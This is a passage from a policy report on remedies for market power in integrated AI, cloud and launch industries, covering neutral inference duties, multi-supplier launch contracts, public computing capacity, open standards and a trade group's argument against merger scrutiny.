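The second duty would apply when an assistant chooses a tool for the user, such as a shop or a travel service. The provider would have to record which tools were eligible, which one the assistant chose and whether any business relationship affected the list. It would not be allowed to systematically favour its own tool over a better one from another company.

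Under the third proposed rule, the provider would have to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and could not punish customers for also using other providers. It could still give volume discounts.

The fourth rule covers restricted models such as Claude Mythos Preview. It would require the provider to publish its reason for the restriction and the technical conditions for a wider release, and to admit every organisation with a comparable need. A restriction that met these terms would normally be lawful. This is a sensible way to tell a real safety measure from an excuse, but publishing the reason would sometimes reveal how to misuse the model.

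Besanson would tolerate small differences in service, because a company that can never favour its own products has less reason to invest in the infrastructure. He suggests a tolerance of 0.10 to 0.15 but does not derive it. He also assumes that lost innovation would cancel 10 to 20 per cent of the benefits. A regulator would have to decide for itself how to combine delays, errors and usage limits into one number, and repeat the tests with every new model. The scheme's great advantage over separation is that auditors could run the paired tests before anyone passed a law, and might find no gap to regulate.

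### Support for rivals

Governments can also reduce a company's leverage by helping its customers to buy elsewhere.

#### Buying launches from several suppliers

In 2014, NASA hired Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX carried its first crew in 2020. Boeing, which many people had expected to be the safe choice, did not carry one until 2024, and NASA brought that crew home on a SpaceX capsule because Boeing's had faults. If NASA had hired only the more established company, it would have depended on Russia to carry its astronauts for years longer.

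The US Space Force now applies the same policy to SpaceX's competitors. In April 2025 it divided 54 planned military launches among three companies.

| Company | Launches | Expected value | Average per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.9 billion | $212 million |
| United Launch Alliance | 19 | $5.4 billion | $282 million |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.4 billion | $341 million |

At SpaceX's average price, the 26 launches that went to the other two would have cost about $2.2 billion less. This is only a rough measure of the policy's cost, since the missions differ and SpaceX might charge more without competitors.

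The purchases have not yet made the Space Force much less dependent on a single supplier. Late in 2026, Vulcan and New Glenn were both out of service, so the Space Force could use only one of the three suppliers it was paying. The policy keeps competitors in business while they develop their rockets, but it cannot ensure that those rockets become reliable. It also helps AI developers only indirectly, since a military launch contract doesn't reserve any flights for them.

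#### Public computing capacity

A "public option" is a service that the government provides alongside private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman propose one for cloud computing, to give developers an alternative to private providers and to put pressure on private prices. Japan was building a public supercomputer for AI companies when they wrote. In the United States, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource in 2023, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years.

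Each megawatt of data centre capacity, including chips, costs about $36 million, so $2.6 billion would buy roughly 72 megawatts. That is enough for about 48,000 chips, but it would leave no money to run them. Anthropic rented almost seven times as many chips from SpaceX under the June terms. A public service of that size could help universities and small companies, but it would not hold down the price a leading developer pays for computing.

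Public money could also go to the companies that the public system should compete with. The plan for the research resource included commercial cloud services, and Narechania and Sitaraman found it unclear how much of the system the government would own. If the government rents chips from Amazon and gives users access to them, it helps those users but adds no capacity, and in a shortage it raises the price for everyone else.

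#### Open technical standards

Standards can make it easier for customers to leave a supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman note that American regulators let customers keep their telephone number when they changed company, so the nuisance of getting a new number no longer tied them to their old one. For AI, they suggest a common interface for sending requests to different models, and easier movement between clouds. They would also consider requiring competing developers to train a shared model together while each kept its own data. This would be much more intrusive, because competitors would have to pool the improvements they now compete to make.

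A common interface for AI models would do less to help customers switch than portable telephone numbers did. A customer that changes models also has to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests, because models answer the same request differently. Xu and colleagues found that required openness can also lead a model's developer to raise its fee.

A large customer can insist on a common standard, as the US Air Force did in the 1990s when it required Boeing and Lockheed to use the same interface between rocket and satellite. This let it move a satellite from one company's rocket to the other's. A similar standard for data-centre satellites would be most useful if it were set before developers had designed their satellites around Starship. But it could also hold back better designs, since much of Starship's promise lies in carrying satellites of a shape that other rockets cannot.

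### The case for leaving integration alone

ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) argues that regulators should not treat vertical AI deals with suspicion by default. ACT is a trade association for app developers. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that it gets much of its money from Apple, so both large and small companies have an interest in its position.

ACT's main argument is that merger reviews take too long. Significant American merger investigations took an average of 12.3 months in 2025, up from 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016, and an AI product can be out of date by the end of one. Start-ups suffer most, because more than 90 per cent of their investors' successful exits are sales to other companies. If those sales become slow and uncertain, investors have less reason to fund start-ups. ACT gives the example of Verisk, a data company, which dropped its purchase of the software firm AccuLynx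 in December 2025 because the FTC had not finished its review by the deal's deadline.

This is a good argument for fast decisions but a weaker one for approving deals, because the average covers only significant investigations, which most mergers never face. SpaceX, for instance, completed its purchases of xAI and Cursor with little or no delay.

ACT also lists deals that brought together useful parts of the AI supply chain. Buying ZT Systems, which designs servers, helped AMD offer complete systems in competition with Nvidia. ACT counts CoreWeave's purchase of the data-centre company Core Scientific among completed deals, as a way to secure power, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted it down in October 2025. This example undermines ACT's case, because CoreWeave still got the power by continuing to rent the company's data centres under long contracts.

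The history of these industries offers better reasons for restraint. Boeing's favouritism towards United helped create the DC-3, and SpaceX's dominance has helped Blue Origin win the largest launch order in history. The FCC made telephone companies separate data processing from telephone service, then later decided that the rule cost too much. A ban on joint ownership in 2015 might have prevented Starlink, which brought internet access to places that had none.

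Narechania and Sitaraman reply that waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves in the economy and in politics. They also think the structure of the industry (chips, cloud, models, applications) is stable enough to regulate even though the products change quickly. This second argument is more convincing for chips and cloud services, where the same few companies have led for years, than for rocket launches as an input to AI. Nobody yet knows whether AI will need rockets, and anyone writing a rule now would have to guess which companies will compete in orbit and what they will buy from one another.

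### What each remedy would require

| Remedy | Harm it addresses | Monitoring it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking or undoing a merger | A new reason to withhold an input from rivals | Advance notice of deals, including those between companies with the same owner |
| Structural separation | Favouring one's own business; funding it from protected profits | Ownership, voting control and exclusive contracts; regular updates to the definition of each layer |
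| Equal terms for launch | Refusals, delays and high prices for rivals' satellites | Order and flight dates, prices and SpaceX's costs |
| Open access to power lines | Refusing or delaying a rival's connection | Connection queues and calculations of spare capacity, preferably by an independent operator |
| Equal terms for computing capacity | Keeping scarce chips from rival developers | Total capacity, the owner's own use and every large contract |
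| Longer notice periods | Sudden loss of computing capacity | Contracts between competitors |
| Neutral Inference | Worse service, biased choice of tools and unjustified limits on strong models | Paired tests for each new model, routing records and lists of partners |
| Several launch suppliers | Dependence on one rocket company | Prices, reliability and delivery dates |
| Public computing capacity | Lack of affordable chips for small developers and researchers | Who receives capacity, and how much of it is new |
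| Open technical standards | High cost of changing supplier | Tests of whether products really work together |
| No new rules | Delay and lost efficiency from regulation | Complaints, prices and evidence of refusals under existing law |
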